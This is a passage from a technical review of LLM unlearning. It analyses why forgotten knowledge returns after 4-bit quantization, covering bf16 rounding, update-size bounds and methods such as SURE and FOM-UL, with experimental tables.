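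These two cases balance out. The following arithmetic is not part of Zhang and colleagues' argument and uses only the rounding formula. If weights lie evenly within their bins, an update *u* smaller than the bin width carries a weight across a boundary with probability

$$p = \frac{|u|}{\Delta}$$

Each weight that crosses moves by a full bin width Δ in the direction of *u*, so the average change in the stored value is

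$$\frac{|u|}{\Delta} \times \Delta \times \text{sign}(u) = u$$

With the update of −0.0004 and bins 0.01 wide, 96% of weights do not move and 4% move by −0.01, so the average change is −0.0004, the same as the original update. Narrower bins make crossings more frequent and smaller, but the average stays the same.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, prove the same result and trace it to work on signal processing from the 1960s. They also measure the noise that rounding adds by the variance of the stored change, $\Delta|u| - u^2$. This noise matters less when many weights act together. For Llama-2-7B with evenly spaced values and groups of 64 weights, their measurements imply a typical bin width of 0.0063. The average update in Mishra and Mehreen's experiment was 0.00003, so about one weight in 210 would move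 to a different bin. A layer's output might depend on 4,096 weights, of which about 19 would move. If all the updates pushed that output in the same direction, their combined effect would be about four times the rounding noise.

By this calculation, the number of weights that stay in the same bin is a poor test of whether unlearning survives quantization. *Forgetting Only What Matters* reports the number of updates larger than half a bin, which is also a poor test because it leaves out smaller updates that move a weight into another bin.

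The result depends on the weights being evenly spread. *Beyond Shadow Weights* (2026), a paper about training models for low precision, gives the general rule that a weight's crossing probability is the probability that it lies within |u| of the boundary it is moving towards. If an update affects only weights that lie well inside a bin, none of them are close enough to cross, and quantization removes the whole update.

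### Rounding during training

Yuan and Yuan argue that this happened in the experiments that showed the reversal. They attribute it to an earlier rounding step, each time the training program saves an updated weight.

Many unlearning programs store weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format which spaces larger values further apart. Near 0.02, the values are about 0.00012 apart, so a step smaller than 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, AdamW rarely changes a weight by much more than 0.00001 per step, so a weight of about 0.02 never changes, no matter how long training continues. Only weights smaller than about 0.004 can be changed by steps this small.

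Yuan and Yuan found that five of seven public unlearning repositories store weights this way by default on a single GPU. In the program that Zhang and colleagues used, 82.9% of the weights never changed. Mishra and Mehreen had found nearly the same share, 82.98%, in their News model. About 99% of the weights that did change were near zero.

Some 4-bit formats are especially coarse near zero. FP4, an alternative to NF4, has levels at 0 and ±0.005 times the scale, but the next levels are at ±0.167, so any weight within ±0.086 times the scale rounds to almost zero. In a block whose largest weight is 0.05, this range extends to ±0.0043 and includes nearly all the weights that training could change. After quantization, these weights are almost the same whether or not the model has been through unlearning. NF4's bin around zero extends only to about ±0.002 in the same block, so more of the changed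 weights can cross a boundary.

#### Changing only the rounding

To test this explanation, Yuan and Yuan repeated unlearning on News with NPO and retain training, and changed only how the program saved the weights. One version used *stochastic rounding*, in which a number 30% of the way from one permitted value to the next rounds up 30% of the time, so small steps add up correctly on average. Another version kept the weights in 32-bit precision during training.

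They stopped each run when its PrivLeak score was closest to that of a retrained model, without looking at the quantized results. The table shows VerbMem, averaged over three seeds. The GPTQ version uses one scale per row of each weight matrix.

| Storage during training | Weights changed | Before quantization | FP4 | GPTQ | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bf16 | 17% | 9.1 | 34.0 | 20.2 | 14.4 |
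| bf16 with stochastic rounding | 77% | 10.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| 32-bit | 71% | 12.7 | 14.8 | 12.6 | 15.5 |

Quantizing to FP4 restored 25 points of VerbMem with ordinary rounding, but about 2 with either alternative. After the full ten epochs, stochastic rounding lowered the FP4 score from 30.2 to 0.09, but it had also made the models forget so thoroughly that their PrivLeak score was +109.6, so the early-stopped runs are better evidence.

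The difference was much smaller with NF4, where the rise was 5.3 points with ordinary bf16 and 2.4 and 2.8 points with the alternatives. Group size also mattered for GPTQ. In a single run with ordinary bf16, VerbMem rose by 10 points with one scale per row but by only 2 with groups of 128 weights. Zhang and colleagues did not report their group sizes for GPTQ and AWQ.

In a TOFU experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Yuan and Yuan also measured what fraction of the update's original size remained along its original direction after 4-bit rounding. With stochastic rounding during training, the fraction was 0.99 for evenly spaced bins and 1.00 for NF4, as the crossing calculation predicts. With ordinary bf16 training, it was 0.24 for evenly spaced bins and 0.66 for NF4.

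#### Changing only which weights move

Stochastic rounding also made the total update larger, so the comparison on News does not isolate the effect of the changed weights' position. A further experiment on the 1-billion-parameter model came closer to isolating it. Yuan and Yuan trained the model entirely in 32-bit precision and let only 9.3% of the weights change, choosing those nearest zero, a random selection, or large ones. The updates were about the same size in all three cases and typically much smaller than a 4-bit bin. The table gives the average probability of the correct forget-set answer.

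| Weights trained | Before quantization | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest zero | 13.8% | 40.0% | 15.4% |
| Random | 15.5% | 14.6% | 15.7% |
| Large | 16.7% | 15.2% | 16.6% |

Only the updates to weights near zero disappeared under FP4. Small updates to a random 9.3% of the weights survived both formats, which contradicts the claim that an update must be large to survive. The results also suggest that restricting an update can make it less robust if the selected weights are near zero.

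The size of the update still matters somewhat. When Yuan and Yuan trained only the near-zero weights of the 7-billion-parameter News model in 32-bit precision, FP4 quantization brought VerbMem back up to only 8.0, compared with about 30 in the ordinary bf16 runs. In the TOFU model, raising the learning rate by 40% cut the FP4 reversal from 26.3 to 7.4 percentage points, even though almost all the changed weights were still near zero.

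A higher learning rate can also prevent the reversal by letting larger weights change their quantized values. In a single run on News, doubling the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered the FP4 score to 0.9. Halving the rate had the opposite effect, raising VerbMem after NF4 to 38.4. Doubling an update that is 1/200 of a bin wide would still leave it far too small to guarantee that the weight moves to another bin.

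### Fragile suppression

Another possible cause is that unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds a fragile adjustment that suppresses it. Any disturbance, including rounding noise, might then break the suppression, even if the average update survived quantization.

Noise alone does not seem to explain the results of Zhang and colleagues. Random damage could disable a suppression mechanism, but it probably would not raise RMU's retain score from 0 to 41.8 or return nearly every other score to the original model's level. Yuan and Yuan applied the same rounding to models in which they had trained random or large weights, and those models did not recover the forgotten answers.

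Rounding noise may still contribute when quantization is very coarse. With evenly spaced 4-bit values and one scale per row or per group of 512 weights, stochastic rounding during training reduced the recovery on News by only 30% to 50%. Yuan and Yuan conclude that severe rounding noise can bring back knowledge without any frozen weights.

### Cases without a reversal

Forgotten knowledge does not always return at 4 bits. Abitante and colleagues hardly saw the effect after ordinary unlearning of all weights, although they repeat the same-bin argument. Across the four methods with a retain loss and both MUSE datasets, no VerbMem score rose after 4-bit quantization, and no forget-set question score rose by more than one point. Some of these models had forgotten little to begin with, but others had forgotten a good deal. For example, the Books model had a VerbMem score of 0 after GA with retain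 training, and the score stayed at 0 after quantization. Zhang and colleagues found a rise from 0 to 17.9 for the same combination.

Papers on newer unlearning methods also report small effects from quantization. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, 4-bit quantization raised VerbMem by 4.7 points to 5.8 on News and left it almost unchanged at 0.9 on Books. *KUDA* (2026), which alters a model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, though 4-bit quantization reduced utility.

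4-bit quantization does not always undo unlearning, even when the unlearning used ordinary bf16 training. When Yuan and Yuan trained this way to remove WMDP's cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, accuracy was 34.0% before FP4 quantization and 33.4% after. They trained only three layers, and about 80% of the weights in those layers were small enough for the updates to change them.

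## How the number of changed weights affects the size of each change

If 4-bit rounding removes small changes, one remedy is to change fewer weights by larger amounts. Abitante and colleagues and *Forgetting Only What Matters* both attribute the return of forgotten knowledge to small updates spread over the whole model. Sadhu and colleagues calculate how much larger each change can be when the update is spread over fewer weights. Their calculation motivates MANSU, which trains only a few MLPs.

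### The square-root rule

The usual measure of an update's total size is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If *n* weights each change by the same amount *u*, the total size is

$$S = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^2} = u\sqrt{n}$$

and each change is therefore $u = S/\sqrt{n}$. Training *n* of a model's *d* weights, with the same total size, makes each change larger by a factor of

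$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Training a quarter of the weights instead of all of them doubles the size of each change. MANSU trains five MLPs that contain 11% of the weights, which gives a factor of 3.0. After MANSU, 3.2% of the weights differ from the original, and the factor for that share is 5.6.

The rule applies only if the total size of the update stays the same, and ordinary training doesn't fix that total. Sadhu and colleagues argue that the retain set does fix it, because a larger update would damage too much of what the model should keep.

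### The retain-loss budget

Their argument uses two quantities. The *budget* ε is the largest acceptable rise in the retain loss. The *Fisher information* of a weight measures how strongly the model's predictions on the retain set react to a small change in it:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The average of $F_i$ over the *n* trained weights is $\bar F$. Sadhu and colleagues state their bound without a proof, but it follows from a short calculation:

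1. For small changes, the rise in the retain loss is approximately $g^\top u + \tfrac{1}{2}u^\top H u$. Here *u* is the list of all the changes, *g* is the gradient of the retain loss, and *H* is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves.
2. Assume that the original model is at a minimum of the retain loss. The gradient is then zero and the first term disappears.
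3. Replace the Hessian with a matrix that has the Fisher values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rise becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i u_i^2$.
4. Assume that all *n* changes have the same size. The rise is then $\tfrac{1}{2}n\bar F u^2$, which must not exceed ε.

Solving for the size of each change gives

$$u \le \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{n\bar F}}$$

The square-root rule reappears here, since the allowed change is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For Llama-3.1-8B, Sadhu and colleagues set the budget to 0.02 and the average Fisher value to about 1. They compare the result with a bin width of 8.4 × 10⁻⁴. (This is about 70% of their estimate for the narrowest NF4 bin, because they multiply it by an adjustable margin.) The bound then works out as follows:

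| Weights trained | Number | Allowed change per weight | Bin width ÷ allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.03 billion | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 380 |
| Five MLPs | 881 million | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 125 |
| Three MLPs | 528 million | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 97 |
| 3.2% of the model | 257 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 67 |
| 0.0007% of the model | 57,000 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |

By this calculation, only about 57,000 weights could each move a full bin, and five MLP neurons contain more than that. Restricting the update to a few MLPs helps, but still leaves far too many weights for each to move a full bin. Sadhu and colleagues draw the same conclusion, which is why MANSU also enforces a minimum size for each change.

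The bound also implies that durable unlearning is harder in larger models. If a method trains the same share of the weights at every model size, the allowed change per weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it would be about a third as large in a model with 70 billion weights as in one with 8 billion. The number of weights that could each move a full bin would stay at 57,000, which is less than one in a million of the larger model's weights. Sadhu and colleagues note that they have not verified this beyond 8 billion weights.

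This prediction assumes that the average Fisher value is the same in models of every size. The sum of the Fisher values equals the average squared length of the gradient for a single example. If this sum stays about the same as models grow, the average Fisher value falls in proportion to 1/*d*, and the predicted dependence on model size disappears.

### How firm the bound is

*Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* (2024) gives some support for replacing the Hessian with the Fisher values. It argues that the two are approximately equal for a pretrained language model that has converged. But convergence on the pretraining text doesn't guarantee a minimum of the loss on a particular retain set, so the gradient term may not be zero.

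Keeping only the diagonal is a bigger simplification. If raising one weight and lowering another have opposite effects on every retain-set answer, both weights could move a long way without damage, but the diagonal formula would count each move as damaging. Null-space methods look for combinations like this, and Sadhu and colleagues base part of MANSU's theory on them. The bound therefore describes updates in random directions better than updates trained to spare the retain set.

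The equal-size assumption matters because Fisher values are very uneven. *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* reports that they are concentrated in a small fraction of the weights. If 1% of the weights accounted for 99% of the total, the average for the remaining weights would be about a hundredth of the overall average. An update that left the sensitive 1% unchanged could then change all the others by ten times as much as the bound allows.

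The most doubtful input is the average Fisher value of 1, which Sadhu and colleagues assumed and did not measure. Quantization itself provides a check, because 4-bit rounding changes nearly every weight. When weights lie evenly within their bins, the average squared rounding error is one-twelfth of the squared bin width. With bins of 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ and a Fisher value of 1, rounding the 7 billion weights in the model's layers would raise the loss by

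$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 7 \times 10^9 \times \frac{(8.4 \times 10^{-4})^2}{12} \approx 200$$

Guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary gives a loss of only about 12. Quantization does far less damage to real models. In Mishra and Mehreen's experiment, for example, 4-bit quantization lowered the original News model's score on questions about the articles to keep from 53.9 to 47.7.

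The average Fisher value must therefore be much smaller than 1. If rounding raised the loss by 0.1, the average would be about 0.0005, and the bound would let every weight in the model change by about 10⁻⁴, or an eighth of a bin. MANSU's own results also conflict with a value of 1. Moving 3.2% of the weights by a full bin each would raise the retain loss by about 90, which is 4,500 times the budget, yet MMLU accuracy fell by only three points. (MANSU avoids the weights with the highest Fisher values, which would account for part of the discrepancy.)

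### Measured changes

Sadhu and colleagues measured how much gradient ascent (GA) changed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B when the model unlearned WMDP's biology questions. One run trained all the weights, and the other trained only the MLPs in layers 14 to 16. The "typical change" here means the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared change.

| GA run | Share of weights trained | Typical change | Total size of the update |
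|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 100% | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.11 |
| Three MLPs | 6.6% | 2.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.49 |

The last column follows from the other two if the typical change for the second run is averaged over only the trained weights. By the square-root rule, training 6.6% of the weights would make each change 3.9 times larger if the total size stayed fixed. The measured ratio is 17.5 because the total size grew by a factor of 4.5.

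Both typical changes are much smaller than the width of a bin. Sadhu and colleagues report them as 1/828 and 1/47 of the bin width, but these ratios correspond to bins 0.001 wide. With their stated width of 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, the fractions are about 1/694 and 1/40.

### The role of the optimizer

The square-root rule fails here because of how the usual optimizers work. Adam and its variant AdamW change each weight at each step by

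$$\eta\, \frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}}$$

where η is the learning rate, $\hat m_i$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, and $\hat v_i$ is a running average of its square. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) The gradient's size largely cancels out. The fraction is close to 1 when the gradient keeps pointing the same way and smaller when it keeps changing sign. In the runs that Yuan and Yuan logged, it never exceeded 1.29, and its median later in training was between 0.17 and 0.44. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) likewise puts the typical step at about the learning rate.

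This formula does not include the number of trained weights. Freezing 93.4% of the model at the same learning rate would leave the steps of the other weights about as large as before, and the total size of the change would shrink by a factor of 3.9. Restriction alone therefore cannot explain the measured ratio of 17.5. The run on three MLPs must have used a higher learning rate, taken more steps, or had gradients that changed sign less often. Sadhu and colleagues list the training settings for MANSU but not for the GA runs, so the cause is unclear.

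Mishra and Mehreen explain the small updates differently. They bound each change by the product of the learning rate, the training time and the largest gradient, and argue that a retain loss keeps changes small by shrinking the gradient. Their bound describes plain gradient descent, but they used AdamW.

Restriction can still help indirectly, because it makes a higher learning rate safer. At a given learning rate, updating fewer weights makes the total update smaller, so the rate can be raised before the update does the same damage. If total size were a good measure of damage, the rate could rise by a factor of $\sqrt{d/n}$. Yuan and Yuan used a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ in the runs that trained 9.3% of a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with their default of 10⁻⁵ for training all weights. The square-root rule would suggest 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. This is only a rough agreement between two chosen settings,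 but it shows how the rule could apply in practice. Someone has to raise the learning rate, because training fewer weights does not by itself make each change larger.

MANSU's settings don't take advantage of this. The method trains for at most 30 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so few weights can move by much more than 3 × 10⁻⁵, about 1/28 of a bin. The same limit would apply if it trained the entire model. The changes reach the size of a bin only because MANSU enlarges them after training.

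The optimizer also weakens the prediction about model size. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with 32-bit storage, Yuan and Yuan measured a typical change of 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ after 125 steps in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ after about 58 steps in the 7-billion-parameter News model. The changes in the larger model were 1.5 times as large, whereas the bound would predict about two-fifths as large. The two runs used different data and learning-rate schedules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, but it does show that changes need not shrink as models grow if the learning rate stays the same.

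Experimenters might choose lower learning rates for larger models. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives a best learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of transformer layers. A model with four times as many layers would use half the rate, and the weight changes would shrink roughly as Sadhu and colleagues predict. The same paper finds that training with weights stored in bf16 needs higher rates to compensate for the steps that rounding suppresses.

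### An average can hide a sparse update

GA's average change of 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ per weight is so small that, for most weights in a model saved in bf16, rounding would erase it. If Sadhu and colleagues compared saved bf16 models, the average must combine a very large number of unchanged weights with a few that changed by much more.

Mishra and Mehreen's News model, in which 83% of the weights never changed, shows this pattern. Its mean change of 2.97 × 10⁻⁵ across all weights implies that the other weights changed by about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ on average, and the largest change was 0.0165. Quantizing the model to 4 bits still reversed the unlearning, even though the whole update was in 17% of the weights.

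### Tiny updates that survived

The GA results pose a harder problem for the whole argument. Training all the weights lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 0.763 to 0.260, a drop of 0.503. If NF4 quantization had rounded the changes away, accuracy should have returned to about the level of the quantized original model. Sadhu and colleagues do not report a 4-bit score for the original, but it was probably not far below 0.763. The quantized GA model scored 0.310, so quantization restored only 0.050, about a tenth of the drop, even though the typical change was hundreds of times smaller than a bin.

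GA had also damaged the model in general. The model's MMLU accuracy was 0.235, slightly below chance, so its low biology score doesn't show that GA had removed biology knowledge in particular. The low score still counts against the rounding explanation. If all the weights had rounded back to their old values, the general damage would have disappeared too, and the model would have answered the biology questions as well as the quantized original.

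Sadhu and colleagues regard the relationship between update size and quantization gap as evidence for their bound. The gap was 0.050 for GA on all weights and 0.027 for GA on three MLPs, where the changes were 17.5 times larger. However, the three-MLP run had also forgotten much less. Its accuracy had fallen by 0.216, and quantization restored about 12% of that loss, compared with 10% for the run on all weights, so by this measure the larger changes brought no improvement. The gaps are also small in absolute terms, since 0.050 on 100 questions is five answers.

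Other models and methods in the same paper also mostly show small gaps. Across eight models and three WMDP subjects, 4-bit quantization changed forget-set accuracy by an average of −0.009 after NPO and +0.005 after SimNPO. Many of these runs had forgotten little, so quantization could restore little. The clearest exception is Qwen-3-8B on the cybersecurity questions, where quantization after SimNPO raised accuracy from 0.270 to 0.403, recovering about half of what the model had lost. For GA on the same model and questions, the paper reports an increase of 0.017 in one table and 0.233 in another.

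Small changes can survive because they carry a few weights across a bin boundary. Yuan and Yuan estimate how clearly the update stands out from the rounding noise. For *n* changes of size *u* that all push in the same direction, with a bin width of Δ, the signal-to-noise ratio is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,u}{\Delta}}$$

This gives about 3,400 for GA on all weights and about 3,650 for GA on three MLPs. Both values are far too high for any single answer, because an answer doesn't depend on every weight in the same way, but comparing them is more informative. The second run made larger changes to fewer weights, and the two effects almost cancel, which fits the finding that similar shares of knowledge returned after both runs.

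The formula also leads to an unexpected result about concentration. If the total size *S* is fixed, then $u = S/\sqrt{n}$, and the ratio becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\sqrt{n}}{\Delta}}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio grows with *n*, the number of changed weights. Concentrating an update of fixed total size in 3.2% of the weights would reduce the ratio to about 42% of its former value. As long as each change is smaller than a bin and the weights lie evenly within their bins, spreading the update out makes it more likely to survive. Concentrating the update guarantees survival only once the individual changes reach the size of a bin.

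### Three more methods compared

A small independent replication of the quantization experiment used TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B and measured the average change under GradDiff (GA combined with ordinary training on the retain set), SimNPO and RMU. The table below shows its results with those of the two GA runs. Scores are the probability of the right answer for TOFU and accuracy for the biology questions. The last column shows the share of the lost score that was recovered.

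| Method | Typical change (× 10⁻⁵) | Original score | After unlearning | After 4-bit quantization | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, all weights (biology) | 0.12 | 0.763 | 0.260 | 0.310 | 10% |
| GA, three MLPs (biology) | 2.1 | 0.763 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 12% |
| RMU (TOFU) | 1.3–1.7 | 0.992 | 0.067 | 0.649 | 63% |
| GradDiff (TOFU) | 2.3–2.8 | 0.992 | 0.028 | 0.672 | 67% |
| SimNPO (TOFU) | 4.9–5.7 | 0.992 | 0.088 | 0.210 | 13% |

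The ranges cover four types of weight matrix. Quantizing the TOFU models to 8 bits changed their scores by less than 0.02.

In the TOFU results, larger changes seem to preserve more of the forgetting. SimNPO's changes were about twice as large as GradDiff's, and it kept most of its forgetting even though its changes were only about 1/16 of the bin width that Sadhu and colleagues use.

RMU fits the pattern less well than it appears to from its average change. The replication applied RMU at layer 7, and its loss produces no gradient in later layers. Yuan and Yuan count only layers 0 to 7 as trained in their own RMU runs. If the replication also trained only those eight layers, the average over all 32 layers understates their change by a factor of four. The typical change in the trained layers would then be about 6 × 10⁻⁵, close to SimNPO's, although far more of the knowledge returned after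 RMU.

Size alone explains the comparison with GA even less well. GA's changes to all the weights were about 20 times smaller than GradDiff's, yet they survived much better. The tasks and measures differ, so the shares are only roughly comparable, but it is hard to attribute such a large difference, in the opposite direction from what size would predict, to the scoring.

The replication also found that 76% of the most-changed weights in GradDiff's MLP output matrices were among the 10% of weights closest to zero. The share was 52% for SimNPO and 23% for RMU, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This matches how bf16 storage blocks small steps for all but the smallest weights. However, closeness to zero doesn't explain the ranking either, since RMU's changes were the least concentrated near zero and 63% of the lost knowledge still returned.

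The 4-bit format may account for some of the difference. For GradDiff on the same model, Yuan and Yuan found that the probability of the right answer rose from 2% to 63% with FP4 but only to 7% with NF4. The replication reports using NF4, but its result of 67% is much closer to their FP4 figure. Different training settings could explain this, or the run may have used FP4, the default in its quantization library.

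Yuan and Yuan's measurements also allow a comparison in which the individual changes are about equally large. They unlearned TOFU authors from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with NPO, storing the weights either in ordinary bf16 or in 32-bit precision:

| Storage during training | Weights changed | Typical change among those weights | Right-answer probability before FP4 | After FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
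| Ordinary bf16 | 9% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 22.8% | 27.3% |
| 32-bit | 61% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The third column converts the published typical change across all weights to an average over only those that changed. The 32-bit run changed seven times as many weights, with changes of almost the same size, and quantization reversed less of its forgetting. The table comes from a single seed, but the 8-billion-parameter model behaved similarly over two seeds. With ordinary bf16 storage, NPO changed 11% of the model's weights, and FP4 quantization raised the probability of the right answer from 14% to 36%. With stochastic rounding, NPO changed 79% of the weights, and the probability rose only from 2.9% to 3.6%.

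## Larger updates in selected modules, layers and low-rank adapters

Freezing most of a model may make a higher learning rate tolerable, though freezing alone doesn't enlarge the changes to the remaining weights. Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which combines freezing with a higher learning rate, to keep forgotten knowledge from returning when a model is quantized to 4 bits. FOM-UL trains a few whole layers, and a third approach puts the update into low-rank adapters. QUAIL trains every weight and relies on an extra loss to make the changes survive quantization.

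### A higher learning rate in a few modules

SURE stands for saliency-based unlearning with a large learning rate. Raising the rate for both the forget loss and the retain loss is the simplest way to get larger changes, but Zhang and colleagues expected two side effects if every weight could move. The forget loss could push the model too far, and the retain loss could fit it so closely to the retain set that it would do worse on everything else. SURE therefore trains only the modules that respond most strongly to the forget set:

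1. Compute the gradient of the forget loss at the original weights.
2. Score each module *i* by the norm of the gradient over its weights:

$$s_i = \|\nabla_{\theta_i} L_{\text{forget}}\|$$

3. Freeze every module whose score is below a chosen percentile (the 90th, 95th or 99th).
4. Train the remaining modules on both losses at a rate between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 224 weight matrices in its layers. If each one counts as a module, a cutoff at the 90th percentile leaves about 22 of them trainable, and one at the 99th leaves two or three. The norm grows with the size of the module, so larger modules tend to score higher. If gradients were equally strong everywhere, an MLP matrix would score 1.6 times as high as an attention matrix because it has 2.7 times as many weights.

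The best learning rate was 10⁻⁴ for all four methods on both MUSE datasets, ten times the rate of the ordinary runs. The weight on the retain loss was usually higher too (20 instead of 2 for the KL term on Books, for example), so SURE differs from the ordinary runs in its retain weight as well as its learning rate and mask. The table shows the results on Books after 4-bit quantization. TriviaQA tests general trivia, and the original model scored only 9.1 on it before quantization.

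| Books, 4-bit | VerbMem | Questions on the novels | Questions to keep | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 | – |
| Retrained | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 | – |
| GA + retain training | 17.9 | 33.7 | 51.9 | 6.0 |
| with SURE | 0.0 | 4.8 | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| GA + KL | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 | 6.2 |
| with SURE | 16.4 | 28.4 | 35.5 | 8.3 |
| NPO + retain training | 66.0 | 31.9 | 53.2 | 6.7 |
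| with SURE | 0.0 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 6.3 |
| NPO + KL | 70.9 | 34.2 | 50.4 | 6.5 |
| with SURE | 16.1 | 36.9 | 34.9 | 8.0 |

SURE kept verbatim recall low in every case, and quantization never raised it. SURE's effect on how well the model answered questions about the novels was much less consistent. With NPO and the KL term, the quantized model could no longer recite much of the text, but it answered the questions as well as the quantized original model did.

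With GA and retain training, the score on those questions fell to 4.8, far below the retrained model's 24.1. This run had also lost its general trivia knowledge: its TriviaQA score was zero even before quantization, compared with 6.7 for the same method without SURE. Yet it still answered questions from the fan encyclopedia in the retain set. The low score on the novels may therefore reflect a loss of nearly all factual recall outside the retain set. Zhang and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that a large rate can bias a model towards the retain data. The retain loss had a weight of 400 in this run, the highest value they tried. (They also report that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The second number is probably a fraction, equal to 20%, because a score of 0.2% would be far worse than guessing.)

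On News, SURE lowered VerbMem after 4-bit quantization from between 25 and 34 to between 19 and 21, compared with 18.5 for the quantized retrained model. But PrivLeak stayed between about −96 and −100, close to the original model's −99.8, so the articles still looked like training data to an attacker. SURE also weakened verbatim forgetting before quantization for the two methods with retain training, raising VerbMem from 0 to 23.5 with GA and from 0.3 to 23.4 with NPO. These higher scores are, however, closer to the retrained model's 20.8.

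### What the mask contributes

Zhang and colleagues repeated the Books experiment at the same high rate without the mask, so that every weight could change. The score on questions to keep fell to 0 for GA with retain training, 1.6 for GA with the KL term and 0 for NPO with the KL term. NPO with retain training instead scored higher on these questions without the mask than with it (54.2 against 46.1) and forgot more about the novels (10.9 against 31.2), but its TriviaQA score was lower (3.0 against 7.3). MMLU scores are of little use for this model, because the original scored only 28.7 and guessing gives 25.

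The mask thus protects utility at a high learning rate, but it seems to do little to help unlearning survive quantization. Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold from the 50th to the 99th percentile on News and report that no quantized version recovered the forgotten knowledge, so training half of the modules was as robust as training 1% of them. For NPO with retain training, VerbMem before quantization stayed between 23.4 and 24.5, while MMLU rose from 33.7 at the 50th percentile to 38.6 at the 99th.

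The higher learning rate may have prevented the reversal for a reason unrelated to bin width. Yuan and Yuan found that at a rate of 10⁻⁵, bf16 storage lets only the smallest weights change. A rate of 10⁻⁴ raises the size limit for these weights from about 0.004 to about 0.03, so the changes no longer cluster in weights near zero, where some 4-bit formats erase them. Yuan and Yuan add that pruning the smallest weights also erases updates to weights near zero.

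Neither experiment trained a random set of modules of the same size for comparison, so the protection could come from training fewer weights rather than from selecting them by gradient score. This would fit the finding by Lee and colleagues that random value vectors did at least as well as selected ones.

### Adding layers until the model forgets

FOM-UL, the method in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, selects whole transformer layers. Its score for layer ℓ takes the retain set into account:

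$$\text{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} L_{\text{forget}}\|}{\|\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} L_{\text{retain}}\| + \varepsilon}$$

The constant ε prevents division by zero. Since both norms grow with the number of weights, the ratio doesn't favour large layers as SURE's score favours large modules. The procedure is as follows:

1. Score all layers once, using the original model, and select those above a threshold, up to a maximum number.
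2. Train matrices in those layers with three losses. One is gradient ascent on the forget set and another is ordinary training on the retain set. The third, the mismatch loss, pushes the model's predictions on forget-set prompts away from the original model's.
3. Measure forgetting. If verbatim recall is above a target, such as 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, unfreeze the next layer in the ranking and train again.

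The paper proves that unfreezing another layer cannot worsen the best achievable forgetting, because the update can leave the new layer unchanged. The proof applies to the best possible small update, which training may not find.

A test on Llama-3.2-1B compared different sets of layers for forgetting TOFU's world facts, which the benchmark normally uses to check knowledge that a model should keep. Scores here are on a scale from 0 to 100, ten times the published values.

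| Layers trained | Verbatim recall of forget set | Utility on retain set |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| Best-scoring layer | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Best four, middle to late | 14.2 | 29.1 |
| Best eight | 13.0 | 29.0 |
| Twelve, from all depths | 12.8 | 28.0 |
| Four early layers | 48.0 | 20.5 |

The two sets of four layers differ only in position, so comparing them is informative. The early layers gave much less forgetting and lower utility than the other set. But Guo and colleagues got their best results from early MLPs, though they used larger models, different facts and a different way of choosing layers.

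### FOM-UL compared with SURE

*Forgetting Only What Matters* combined both selection methods with the same three base losses, again on Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's world facts:

| Base loss | SURE: recall | SURE: utility | FOM-UL: recall | FOM-UL: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 20.8 | 19.8 | 29.6 | 24.2 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 23.4 |
| KL-based | 19.0 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 23.6 |

SURE produced considerably more forgetting than FOM-UL with GA and the KL-based loss, and almost the same amount with NPO. FOM-UL preserved more utility in every case. The full version of FOM-UL, which uses all three of its own losses, did better than any of these combinations. Its recall was 12.4, above the example target of 5, and its utility was 29.0, the same as the original model's.

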